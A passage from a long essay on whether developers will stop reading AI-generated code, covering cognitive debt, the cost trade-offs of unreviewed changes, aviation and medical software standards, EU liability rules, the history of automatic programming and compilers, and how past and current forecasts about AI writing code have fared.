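One objection is that these developers have gained control, because a few people can now reshape a program that once needed a large team, and they gain design skills in place of the coding skills they lose. Programmers were also pasting in code they had barely read long before agents existed. These points can hold for each developer even as people in general become less able to check what their software does. Bun is better evidence that control can become indirect than that anyone has lost it.

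Hochstein's post objects more broadly that nobody understands large systems anyway. He retells a story from the engineer Louis Bucciarelli, who heard a sociologist complain that fewer than 20% of Americans knew how their telephone worked. Bucciarelli wondered whether the sociologist knew about call routing, echo suppression, satellites or the financing of telephone companies, and whether anyone knew all of it. Hochstein concludes that knowledge of such systems is always partial, but acknowledges that AI will make this worse.

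Storey agrees that no individual ever needed to understand a whole system. She asks only that the team together understand it well enough to change it safely. A system that no one person understands completely is very different from one with parts that nobody understands at all. A commenter on Surfing Complexity who helped to build a digital telephone switch in 1977 remembers that programmers relied on a veteran engineer called George, going to him all day to ask what some piece of old equipment would do next. George would think for a bit or look in his binders, and could tell them without needing to understand the whole network.

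Plenty of old programs are still running after the people who understood them have left. Naur calls such programs dead. Wardley concedes that organisations find the lost understanding hard to recover, though he says they still manage it. Old programs have usually been in use long enough for people to find their faults, unlike new code from an agent. They do show that a company can rely for a long time on software that nobody there understands, as long as it rarely needs to change it.

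AI might make that understanding much easier to recover, because an agent can read an abandoned program and explain it on request. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 sources by practitioners, found AI described both as a cause of lost understanding and as a possible way to restore it.

How far to trust this remedy depends partly on how well agents understand code themselves. In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) gave six agents artificial programming tasks of increasing size. The agents stayed near perfect on most of the tasks, often by writing a script to do the searching or editing. But when they had to move the logic shared by two similar pieces of code into one place and keep every difference, their accuracy fell as the code grew. They relied too much on names and had trouble with single-line differences,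 such as `>` in one piece and `>=` in the other.

The study tested models' edits rather than their explanations, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it used, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its results are a reason to check an agent's account of subtle code, but they are weak evidence of what agents will be unable to explain in a few years. Storey has a different worry that better models would not remove. If an AI also writes the explanations, a team can have excellent documents that nobody has thought about, and mistake having them for understanding the software.

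### Keeping a mental model true

Sanfilippo advises people to stop reading code, but his view is closer to Naur's than that advice suggests. He says of his own AI-written software, "You have to understand how things work". He and the people who defend reading code disagree about whether a person can form a mental model of a program, and keep it accurate, from design files, an agent's answers and QA.

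Group B's experience is a reason for caution about relying on design files. Its members had long written discussions of the compiler's design and still missed what group A saw immediately. But Sanfilippo's developer can question an agent that has just read the whole program, and the agent might object to a clumsy patch as group A did. Checking whether it does would be a fair modern test of Naur's claim.

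In a February blog post, Storey (2026) proposed a much stricter rule: at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. This would protect people's understanding of the software, but a team could work only as fast as its members learn and would lose most of the speed that agents offer.

Storey's later paper, *Cognitive Tours* (2026), is more of a compromise. It presents a tool in which people write short accounts of a program's goals and design decisions and link them to the code and tests. The tool uses AI to check for outdated accounts and generate questions, but by default a person writes the answers. Storey expects the effort of writing to build understanding.

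She also reports that such a record can quickly become false. In one evening of AI-assisted work on the tool itself, she made more than 20 changes and recorded none of them in its map. The next day she had the AI compare the map with the recent changes. The top item on its list was a design decision that contradicted one still marked as accepted. She writes that a colleague joining that day would have learned from the map the opposite of what the code did.

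This case supports both sides. A written model became inaccurate overnight, even though the person maintaining it studies this problem and had built a tool to prevent it. But the AI found the contradiction without her having to search the code line by line, which is how Sanfilippo would want it found. Even with that prompt warning, she took some days to correct the model.

Storey plans to compare explanations written by people, AI, and both together, partly by testing how well readers can predict what a program will do. To settle the disagreement with Sanfilippo, the experiment would also need a group that can read the explanations and question an agent but never opens the code.

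## The view that it depends on what a failure would cost

Most people on either side of this argument make exceptions. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk and regulated code, and Ewerlöf sees no need to read a prototype or a program that only its author uses. Osmani bases his whole position on such differences in his September 2026 essay. He expects people in every industry to stop reading most code line by line once they have another sound basis for trusting it, and he thinks some industries will reach that point much sooner than others. In his view, the pace depends on what it costs to check work that nobody read and to undo a failure that the checks miss.

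Osmani spent more than 14 years at Google and now works at Anthropic on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic stands to earn more as its customers let agents do more, and customers who read every line of generated code can use only so much of it. He says he builds such tools because he believes in them.

His opinion has also changed quickly. He now withdraws the advice to review every line, which was about two years old. As late as January 2026, in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, he accepted that developers working alone would read only key parts, but he wanted a person to go through the security threats in any change that touched logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input. Later that year, in *Agentic Code Review*, he said that how much review a change gets should depend on its "blast radius" (what happens when it breaks), how long the code will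 last, and how many people need to understand it.

The September argument keeps the blast radius but doesn't consider the other two separately. This omission matters because a program can run for years without failing while the people responsible for it lose the ability to change it, as Naur feared. Neither of Osmani's costs would reflect that loss until somebody needed a change. Osmani knows about the problem, and the summary of a post he wrote in July warns that people who stop reading will stop understanding their software.

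### Putting numbers on the two costs

Osmani gives no figures, but a little arithmetic shows how the costs work together. Let R be the cost of having a person read a change, and C the cost of the extra checks that would replace the reading. Let L be the loss from a serious fault, and d the added chance that such a fault gets through when nobody reads. Leaving the change unread is then cheaper when

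C + d × L < R

Suppose reading a change takes an hour and costs £80, the checks used instead cost £5, and one more serious fault gets through for every 100 unread changes. Reading then saves money only if a fault would cost more than £7,500. If a fault costs £500, not reading costs an average of £10 per change, compared with £80 for reading. If a fault costs £100,000, not reading costs an average of £1,005 per change.

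A team facing the £100,000 fault could still stop reading if it got d below about 1 in 1,300. But to know that it had, it would need records of many thousands of changes and of what went wrong with them. The more a failure costs, the harder it is to show that the replacement for reading is good enough.

High stakes don't always favour having a person read the code, though. If tests and AI reviewers together catch more than a person does, d is negative, and a company with a lot to lose should care most about the automatic checks. Osmani cites an Anthropic analysis of past claude.ai failures, which found that automated review could have stopped about a third of the bugs responsible, so human readers do miss things that a machine can find. Using both may work best, and the dispute would then be about what a person adds after the automatic checks.

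### From a personal script to flight control

Someone using a script to rename their holiday photos can copy the folder first, run the script, check the result and restore the copy if something went wrong. Reading the code could easily take longer than having an agent write it again. A developer at threedots.tech describes a non-critical feature that ran to 50,000 lines and seemed to work. He would have shipped it unread in a side project, but thought the risk of an outage was too big in a serious product. Still, a program's size and audience are imperfect guides to the risk, since even a ten-line personal script can permanently delete files that have no backup.

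With a web feature, such as the online shop's discount, the team can release it to a few customers, watch the figures, and restore the old version within minutes if something looks wrong. That is a strong reason to read less of the code, but the team can't fix a problem until somebody notices it. The shop would have overpaid refunds on discounted goods for weeks before a complaint or an accountant revealed the error, and restoring the old code wouldn't bring the money back. The same thing happens at a much larger scale. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a faulty Microsoft fix that was in production for over three months before an outage in November. Microsoft said AI agents played no part in the outage.

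Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta whom Osmani discusses, shows how far one person can go at this end of the range. Chen runs 20 to 30 agents at once, ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. He puts his effort into detailed plans and has built an automatic gate that every change must pass. Osmani considers this approach rational for someone with no large team and no decade-old system to maintain, but expects bad results if a team with many users copies it.

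A payments ledger, the record of who has paid whom, is easier to check than most software but much harder to repair. In double-entry bookkeeping every debit has a matching credit, so a program can confirm after each transaction that the books balance. A bank that replaces its ledger can also run the old one alongside the new one and compare the results. But wrong entries soon spread to customers' statements, tax records and other banks, and staff must then find and correct each one. The balance check also misses some errors. If a shop refunds £20 for an item that cost the customer £18, the books still balance because both sides of the entry show £20. Osmani says that applying "tests pass, ship it" to a payments system leads to incidents even though the tests passed.

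Nobody can roll back flight-control software while the plane is in the air. Aviation authorities aim for catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach that total, so no test programme could demonstrate the rate directly. Regulators therefore look at how a company made and checked the software. Having people read the code is also relatively affordable here, because the code changes slowly and an hour's review costs very little compared with losing an airliner.

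### What binding rules require

Aircraft makers normally get their software approved by following DO-178C, a standard from December 2011. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, lists it in *AMC 20-115D* as one acceptable way to meet its requirements, but the standard isn't a law, and a company could propose another way. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a software failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. At level A, a company has to meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the developer must do the checking. The company must also trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that cover it, and trace the code back to the requirements.

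At levels A to C, the company must review or analyse the source code against the detailed requirements. A review is generally done by a person working through the code with a checklist, but a tool can do much of an analysis, so the standard comes close to requiring human reading without strictly doing so. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the industry, a company that automates a check and doesn't plan to go over the tool's output by hand must first qualify the tool, which means showing that it can be trusted for that job. There are five grades of qualification, and the strictest takes nearly as much work as level A flight software.

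Under DO-178C, a company may let an agent write flight-control code today without qualifying the agent, provided that the company then verifies the code exactly as if a person had written it. This saves the work of writing the code but not of reading it. To avoid the reading as well, the company would have to qualify either the agent or the tools that check its work. Qualifying the agent is hard because, as Osmani points out, a language model doesn't reliably repeat its output the way older code generators do. Qualifying the checking tools looks more promising, since they can miss an error but can't introduce one, and the standard sets a lower bar for them. Companies can also use formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a mathematical specification, which a supplement to DO-178C has covered since 2011.

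The rules for medical software are looser. IEC 62304, first published in 2006, is another standard that manufacturers follow to satisfy regulators. As amended in 2015, it divides software into class A, where no injury is possible, class B, where an injury would not be serious, and class C, where somebody could die or be seriously hurt. The maker of a drug pump in class C has to write a detailed design, verify each unit of code against criteria set beforehand, and link the requirements, tests and safeguards against known hazards to one another. The manufacturer chooses how to verify the code. Code review is a common choice, but a manufacturer could justify other methods, and the standard doesn't require someone other than the author to do the checking.

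The two European laws cover far more software and have less to do with how people write it. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products with a digital component sold in the EU, though not to a shop that exists only as a website. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security holes that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. They will have to assess risks, list the main software components, test and review security regularly, and fix vulnerabilities without delay. An outside body has to assess some riskier products, such as firewalls, but most manufacturers may assess their own.

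The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. A manufacturer must pay for injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data caused by a defect, even if it wasn't careless, so having read every line of the code is no defence. But a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where the technology makes proof excessively difficult for the injured person. A company that can't explain its own program will struggle to rebut that presumption. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a faulty ledger or a wrong refund.

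| Rule | Must a person read the code? | Independent checking | Traceability | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, levels A to C | Usually, unless a qualified tool or a proof replaces it | Yes, most of all at level A | Requirements to code to tests, in both directions | Company seeking approval |
| IEC 62304, class C | No; the manufacturer chooses how to verify | Not required | Requirements, tests and hazard controls | Manufacturer |
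| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Outside assessment for some riskier products | List of components and technical records | Manufacturer |
| Product Liability Directive | No | No | No, but courts can order disclosure | Manufacturer, even without fault |

None of the four bans AI from writing the code, and all of them leave an identifiable company responsible. They clearly rule out only one of the four claims about the future of software, the claim that nobody will be accountable.

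Official guidance on AI has mostly dealt with AI that runs inside a product, which raises different problems from ordinary code that an AI wrote. NASA's software handbook, for example, calls for a safety case covering hazards such as hallucinations and unsafe use of tools, tests built around those hazards, and monitoring while the system runs. A navigation program that an AI agent wrote can't hallucinate during a mission, but it may contain a mistake the agent made.

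Engineers are working out where language models fit in safety-critical development. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper published by the engineering society SAE, reviews possible uses throughout the life of a safety-critical system and warns that the models' output may not meet the system's quality requirements. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) presents a method for drafting requirements with fine-tuned models, in line with the DO-178C supplement on model-based development. If a model drafts the requirements and an agent writes code to match, traceability will show that the two agree, but somebody still has to judge whether the requirements describe a safe aircraft.

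### Institutions and the pace of change

Rules like these are one reason to expect slow change even if agents become excellent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving fast and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in safety-critical fields the use of AI trails its invention by decades.

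Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing, the bottleneck, could become faster without becoming less safe. The equivalent question for flight software is what evidence would justify replacing a human reviewer with an AI one. DO-178C already has a procedure for raising that question, though it was not designed with language models in mind.

Their claim is about society as a whole, and it fits some kinds of software much better than others. It describes avionics well, because a manufacturer can't sell an uncertified aircraft however good its agents are. It is less convincing for web companies, which didn't need an outside authority's approval before agents took over most of the coding. This contrast fits Osmani's account, but it also suggests that the severity of a failure affects the pace of change partly through institutions. Aviation changes slowly both because crashes are terrible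 and because earlier crashes led governments to create regulators that can refuse approval. Software that could do comparable harm but has no such regulator might change as fast as an online shop's software.

### Competition can set the pace instead

In Osmani's argument, a team weighs its costs and decides how much code to read. But competition may limit that choice. If a rival ships twice as much by leaving code unread, a careful company can lose its customers before failures in that code hurt the rival.

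Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They call human attention the bottleneck. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, and that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A manager who sees agents idle will be tempted to remove whatever they are waiting for, including a person's approval.

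Martin accepts the risk of unread code in exchange for speed, and one person can make that choice for himself. In a company, the person who wants the speed is often not the one who gets called at night when the software fails. Osmani mentions an engineer, two weeks into a job at a big company, who posted about spending the day pressing enter on code that nobody reads. The post drew more than eight million views. Osmani thinks such companies are moving in the right direction but have rushed ahead without first building the checks.

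Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, an adviser's reply to Kapoor and colleagues, concedes that organisations which redesign their controls in a hurry may regret it. But he argues that the tools arrive even if an institution changes nothing, and that old habits then shape how people use them. Some approval steps exist for very good reasons, and others are "simply habit wearing a compliance badge". He advises organisations to work out which are which before a vendor's timetable forces them to decide. Readers can also mistake a piece about urgency for a call to abandon controls. In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* (2026), Charity Majors, a co-founder of the monitoring company Honeycomb, had to explain that her earlier piece, about AI enthusiasts being in a race against time, had not told everyone to drop code review at once.

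The best evidence that teams can stop reading code without deciding to comes from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. It followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, and Osmani reports its March 2026 results in *Agentic Code Review*. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani finds this figure the hardest to dismiss "because nobody chose it". The reviewers couldn't keep up, and teams with disciplined practices fared no better than the rest.

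That is a problem for any policy of reading according to risk, because overloaded reviewers may skip the changes that reach them last instead of those that matter least. However, Osmani doesn't give the share of merges that went unreviewed before the rise, and developers were merging considerably more changes overall, so part of the increase may only reflect the larger total. The figure also counts a corrected spelling on a help page the same as a new rule for refunds. If most of the unread changes were minor, these teams were doing roughly what Osmani recommends without planning to, but if many were as serious as a refund rule, the teams had taken on risks that nobody had weighed.

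## Forecasts before modern AI, and the comparison with compilers

Forecasts that computers would take over programming are almost as old as programming, and nearly all of them were about who would write the code. The best precedent for leaving code unread is the compiler. Decades ago, programmers largely stopped reading the machine instructions that compilers produce, and people who expect the same to happen with source code often cite this.

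### From automatic programming to CASE tools

In the early 1950s programmers wrote in machine code, or in assembly language, which gives each machine instruction a short name. People used the term "automatic programming" for any system that took over part of this work. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls promoters who claimed their systems had an almost human ability to understand users' needs. The systems actually did clerical work, were hard to use, and slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten.

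In November 1954, the IBM team developing the FORTRAN language and its compiler wrote that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". John Backus, who led the team, later called them "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging. The team also told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and kept giving that estimate for more than two years.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, made the best-known forecast in a 1960 essay about how companies would be run in 1985. Some people feared that programmers would become a powerful elite. Simon thought the occupation was far more likely to become extinct, because computers would increasingly program themselves and compilers would get better at handling the irregularities of ordinary language. People who retell the forecast tend to leave out this comparison. There were far more programmers in 1985 than in 1960.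 The advances he predicted did come, but about four decades after 1985.

Researchers at SRI, a Californian institute, were more careful about dates. Their early text *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems* said it seemed inevitable that computers would "eventually" design algorithms too, and they expected automatic theorem proving to help. With no date attached, the forecast was hard to prove wrong. Computers do design algorithms now, though mainly through language models rather than theorem proving.

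In February 1981 a British magazine, Personal Computer World, introduced The Last One, a program that "could become the last one ever written by a human being". According to Tebbutt (1981), the user defined the data files, then built a rough flowchart by choosing steps such as "set index to end of file" from menus. The program asked questions to fill the gaps, wrote two versions in the language BASIC, ran both and kept the better one. Most of the programs Tebbutt saw took five or six minutes to generate and were 100 to 200 lines long.

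He called them "absolutely bug free" and said that if one didn't work properly, the fault would be in the logic of the user's design. That definition of a bug excludes design mistakes, such as the online shop refunding £20 for an item bought at £18.

In a conference paper that April, *Development of The Last One*, Tebbutt wrote that the program was "almost certain to beat the best programmer for both speed and accuracy". Such program generators proved useful for accounts and stock control, where most of the work is entering, storing, finding and printing records, but they couldn't write a word processor or most games. In 1999 a note in the journal Work Study, also called *The last one*, asked whether anybody remembered the product. Tebbutt's forecast about jobs was much more accurate. He expected cheaper programs to lead people to computerise things they would never have considered before,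 and so to create more work in data processing than they destroyed.

In 1982, the consultant James Martin published a book called *Application Development Without Programmers*. In its preface, which Willison quotes in *Application development without programmers*, Martin writes of new languages that "promise to change the entire fabric of DP development" (DP is data processing). With these "nonprocedural" languages, users would state the result they wanted, such as a list of customers who owe more than £100, and the computer would work out the steps. Many of them were known as fourth-generation languages. The market research firm INPUT (1984) believed that both programmers and nonprogrammers were adopting them very rapidly.

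A year later INPUT quoted E. F. Codd, the inventor of the relational database, complaining that no definition of a fourth-generation language, including Martin's, was "worth its salt". Without a good definition, nobody could measure how far these languages had spread, so the forecast couldn't be tested. Loker's 2026 forecast that "most developers" will stop looking at code has the same weakness. The most successful fourth-generation language still in use is the database language SQL, and programmers wrote much of the SQL in use today.

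In the late 1980s, many people had high hopes for computer-aided software engineering, or CASE. Analysts would draw diagrams of a company's data and procedures, and a tool would check the diagrams against each other and generate much of the code. Many companies bought the tools but didn't use them. Chris Kemerer reported in 1992 that a year after the tools were introduced, 70% were never used and only 5% were widely used. Parts of CASE survive in modelling software, including some for aircraft and cars, but most programmers kept writing code by hand.

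### What critics at the time thought was wrong

David Parnas had heard throughout his career that automatic programming would solve the software problem. In 1985 he wrote a set of short essays explaining why he thought nobody could build trustworthy software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. One of them was about automatic programming. In the oldest paper he knew on the subject, from the 1940s, Saul Gorn asked whether automatic programming was feasible and concluded that it was. Gorn meant an assembler, which would let the programmer write a code such as CLA and have the computer punch the right holes in a paper tape. Later the phrase meant FORTRAN. Parnas concluded that it had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available".

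On this account, automatic programming kept succeeding, but people stopped counting each success as automatic. Parnas saw two ways to go further. The user could specify the steps to take, but that is really writing a program. Or the user could specify only the result, but then the computer usually produces something "woefully inefficient", and people make mistakes in such specifications too. The objection about efficiency no longer holds in general, because agents routinely turn descriptions of results into usable programs, but people still make mistakes in those descriptions.

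Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, quoted Parnas in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. Brooks separated the essential difficulty of software, which is deciding exactly what a program should do and how its parts fit together, from the accidental difficulty of expressing those decisions in code. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. The arithmetic is simple. If a share *a* of the work is accidental and a tool removes all of it, the work goes faster by a factor of

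1 / (1 − *a*)

A tool that removes half the work therefore doubles the speed, and a tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least 0.9. Brooks doubted that *a* was still that high, since high-level languages had already removed much of the accidental difficulty.

The decade his forecast covered ended in 1996 without a silver bullet. But the formula's limit applies only to tools that leave the essential work to people, and agents now do some of that work. They propose designs, choose data structures, and can ask what should happen to a returned item, but they can't settle what the shop's manager wants if she hasn't decided.

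Charles Rich and Richard Waters worked on the Programmer's Apprentice at MIT, an early attempt at an AI assistant for programmers. In *Automatic Programming* (1988), they criticized the "cocktail party" description of automatic programming, in which an end user writes a brief requirement and gets an efficient program back. They developed the argument in *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992). The cocktail-party system would deal directly with end users, work in any field, and need no human help, but every real approach gave up one of these features. A compiler still needed a programmer, a program generator covered only a narrow field, and an assistant left much of the work to people. A system with all three features would have to be an expert in every field, and Rich and Waters saw "no hint" that AI was anywhere near that. They also considered conversation in ordinary language far beyond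 the AI of the day.

Current agents come close to having all three at once, so those objections largely no longer apply. The argument about requirements has held up better. Rich and Waters used the example of a cash machine. It is easy to write that a customer inserts a card, enters a password and chooses an amount, but a complete requirement would also have to cover every screen, every possible error in the communication lines, and protection against fraud inside the bank. They thought no requirement could be complete, so a good system would have to make sensible assumptions and then explain them, so that users could correct the wrong ones. They also thought it was a mistake to expect less programming, because people would use any gain in productivity to build software that was "enormous rather than merely huge".

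Their project didn't produce a practical assistant. One obstacle, according to the 2015 paper *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice (Again)*, was that programmers had to keep interrupting their work to record the reasons for their decisions. Storey had the same problem with her own tool in 2026.

### How programmers stopped reading machine code

In 1954 most programmers believed that a machine couldn't write efficient code, because the systems of the day were slow. IBM's new 704 computer made it harder for a compiler to match handwritten code. Earlier machines spent most of their time on arithmetic with decimal fractions, which hid a lot of waste elsewhere. The 704 did that arithmetic about ten times faster, "leaving inefficiencies nowhere to hide", as Backus put it. He feared that customers would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, so his team put most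 of its effort into efficiency and considered the language design easy by comparison.

The economic case for trying was also strong. Programmers cost a computer centre at least as much as the computer did, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time. Together, programming and debugging could account for three quarters of the cost of running the machine. Even so, when Backus and his colleagues presented their plans to customers, most of the audience didn't believe them.

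Working programs changed their minds. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes a user who wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The results were wrong, so he studied them, traced the error to one of his statements, corrected it and recompiled. He never looked at the contents of the machine's memory. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging, and would not have made it run appreciably faster.

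Each of his statements stood for about 21 instructions. Roger Clarke, in a history of programming languages, notes that commentators thought programmers wrote a similar number of lines a day in any language, so a more powerful language raised their productivity roughly in proportion to its power.

IBM released the FORTRAN compiler in April 1957, a little over three years after it was proposed. A year later, more than half of the 26 computer centres in a survey were using FORTRAN for over half of their problems. By autumn 1958, about 18 months after its release, the compiler was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 or so IBM 704 computers in use.

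Those figures measure who wrote the instructions, and nobody counted who read them. The change was also much slower elsewhere. Backus and Heising (1964) explain in *FORTRAN* that programmers could still use symbolic machine code for the parts of a job that didn't suit the language. Many operating systems were still written in assembly language into the 1970s. A few specialists still read a compiler's output when they need extra speed or suspect a bug in the compiler.

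The doubts of 1954 were about speed, and programmers could settle them by timing the compiled program and the handwritten one on the same problem. Most of today's doubts about agents are about whether the code they write is correct, including in situations nobody has tried, and no measurement that simple will settle them.

### Where the comparison holds

| | Compiler | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
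| Precision of input | A program in a language with exact rules | A request in ordinary language, usually incomplete |
| Repeatability | Normally the same output from the same input, version and settings | Often a different program each time |
| Meaning to check against | The definition of the language | What somebody wanted, perhaps partly written down |
| Who finds the errors | Everyone who uses the compiler | Mainly the people who use that one program |

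One of the first copies of the FORTRAN compiler to leave IBM was a deck of about 2,000 punched cards, which apparently reached a Westinghouse laboratory in April 1957 without a label or instructions. The staff guessed what it was and tried a test program. The compiler reported that a particular statement lacked a comma. After they fixed it, the program printed 28 pages of correct results, with a few layout errors. An agent given the request for a 10% discount would probably write a working program with a refund rule nobody chose, rather than report that the rule was missing.

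Because compilers are repeatable, a FORTRAN programmer can keep the source code, change it when necessary, and compile it again. Most people who use agents keep the generated code and lose track of the requests that led to it. They could instead keep a specification and regenerate the program from it each time, but anything the specification leaves open might then change between versions. For example, if it doesn't say how to calculate refunds on discounted items, a customer could get £18 back for an item in March and £20 in April. Fixing the agent's random seed could make its output more repeatable, but it wouldn't fill the gaps in the specification.

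When a program has a fixed meaning, people can find a compiler's mistakes without knowing what the program is for. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr at the University of Utah relied on this in a 2011 study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, avoiding constructs whose result the C standard leaves open. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different result from the others, that compiler was almost certainly wrong.

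"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert, a compiler with a formally verified core, performed best, and the errors found in it were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

Programmers have long trusted tools that sometimes make serious mistakes, and people who defend using code nobody has read are right that coding agents don't have to be perfect either. The random programs used to test compilers combine features in ways ordinary code seldom does, so the number of bugs they reveal overstates the danger to most users. Programmers trust compilers because when a program misbehaves, the fault is nearly always in the source code rather than in the compiler's translation of it. Nobody can yet assume that bugs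 in an agent's code come from the instructions it was given.

The method is harder to apply to coding agents. Yang and colleagues never saw a majority of compilers give the same wrong answer, but several agents given the discount request could easily all refund the list price, because nothing in the request rules that out.

Compilers also benefit from having many users. During 1957 customers sent Backus's team many error reports by telegram, letter and phone. Each section of the compiler had an author who could explain even its most surprising output. The team sent corrections to every installation, so when one laboratory found a fault, it was fixed for all of them. A mistake in an agent's code is usually in just one organization's program, and that organization has to find it. Better models can make such mistakes rarer for everyone, but they don't repair the programs that earlier models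 wrote.

### Dijkstra's objection to ordinary language

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that people who wanted to program in their native tongue had misunderstood why programming was hard. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1979) argues that formal symbols are a privilege because a few simple rules can exclude all sorts of nonsense. He describes the "naturalness" of ordinary language as the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". As evidence from history, he says that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and that progress resumed when Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz introduced symbols. He credits symbols with letting schoolchildren do what once took a genius.

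He also argued that moving work to the machine does not necessarily leave less for the person, because the two then have to communicate across the new boundary between them. He suspected, from what he called a gut feeling, that machines programmed in English or Dutch would be as hard to use as to make.

Machines that take instructions in ordinary language were hard to make, but Dijkstra was wrong that they would be hard to use. The shop's manager can get a working discount from one sentence, which she could not have done in 1979. Agents still depend on formal notation, though, because they translate her sentence into Python, whose rules exclude a great deal of nonsense. Dijkstra's objection now applies most to people who read only the English. "10% off any order of £50 or more" looks complete but omits returns, the kind of gap he thought ordinary language hides.

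A precise text can also be easier to read, as the Python version of Breunig's library was. But an agent can also answer questions about the Python in English, and Dijkstra's essay doesn't cover machines that can do this.

### How far the old failures count against today's forecasts

Jain, Loker and Ball make forecasts similar to those that failed from Simon through The Last One, but the earlier tools failed largely because they couldn't do the work. None could take an ordinary request for almost any kind of program and carry it out, as current agents can. The earlier failures are therefore very weak evidence of how much code AI can write. Some of the best sceptics' claims are also out of date, including those of Rich and Waters on general-purpose systems and Dijkstra on ordinary language. Aalto University's *Automated Software Engineering*, a course that covers language models, still calls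 full automation a myth, but its example of what models can do is solving "some" reported problems on GitHub, which agents surpassed some time ago.

People also retell failed forecasts because they are funny, so the famous ones are not a fair sample. A list of tasks that experts wrongly declared impossible to automate, such as writing efficient machine code in 1954, would make today's forecasts look much better.

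The old record is more useful on the points that didn't depend on how weak the tools were. Each time programming took less work, people asked for more software, and the number of programmers grew. That might not happen again if agents can meet the new demand themselves, but the pattern is a good reason to doubt any forecast that counts only the work saved. Whichever tool had produced a program, users also kept working out what they wanted only after they saw it running. And forecasters who were right about the direction could be wrong about the date by decades, as Simon was, which is a reason to doubt promises of change within 12 months.

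Compilers are the one case in this history where most people stopped reading a kind of code. They still read source code, which specifies exactly what the program will do and which the compiler must follow. Parnas's pattern suggests that English specifications will be the next source code, and files like Sanfilippo's DESIGN.md look like a step in that direction. But no language definition fixes what the English means, so anyone who doesn't read the Python needs another way to check that it does what the English describes.

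## What company heads and developers have forecast since 2023

Herbert Simon gave his forecast 25 years to come true, but the heads of today's AI companies often give theirs a year or less, so several of their deadlines have already passed. Grading these forecasts fairly takes care because almost none of the forecasters set resolution criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. Graders have to choose the criteria afterwards, and their choice can change whether a forecast counts as a failure or a success.

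### Amodei's 90%

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, it might be writing essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program was for, settle its overall design, fit it to other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually, but gave no date.

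Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, quoted the "may" in Amodei's forecast correctly, but a photo caption in the same article omits it and has him predicting that AI will write all code within a year.

Amodei also didn't make clear whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was badly wrong. In September 2025, two reporters at The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI had written 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but DX, which sells tools for measuring software teams, got a similar figure by asking developers at 266 companies: AI wrote 22% of merged code in the last quarter of 2025.

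Amodei may have meant code at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research about seven months after the forecast, called this the charitable reading. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged across the company, and judged the forecast probably false. The estimate draws on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders can't check it. The share would have been closer to 90% than to 50% if it had counted every useful piece of code, including scripts run only once.

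On some teams at Anthropic, AI did write about 90% of the merged code, though the author believed these teams were a minority. Amodei was right if he meant only those teams, but few people who heard him talk about "the code" would have understood him that way.

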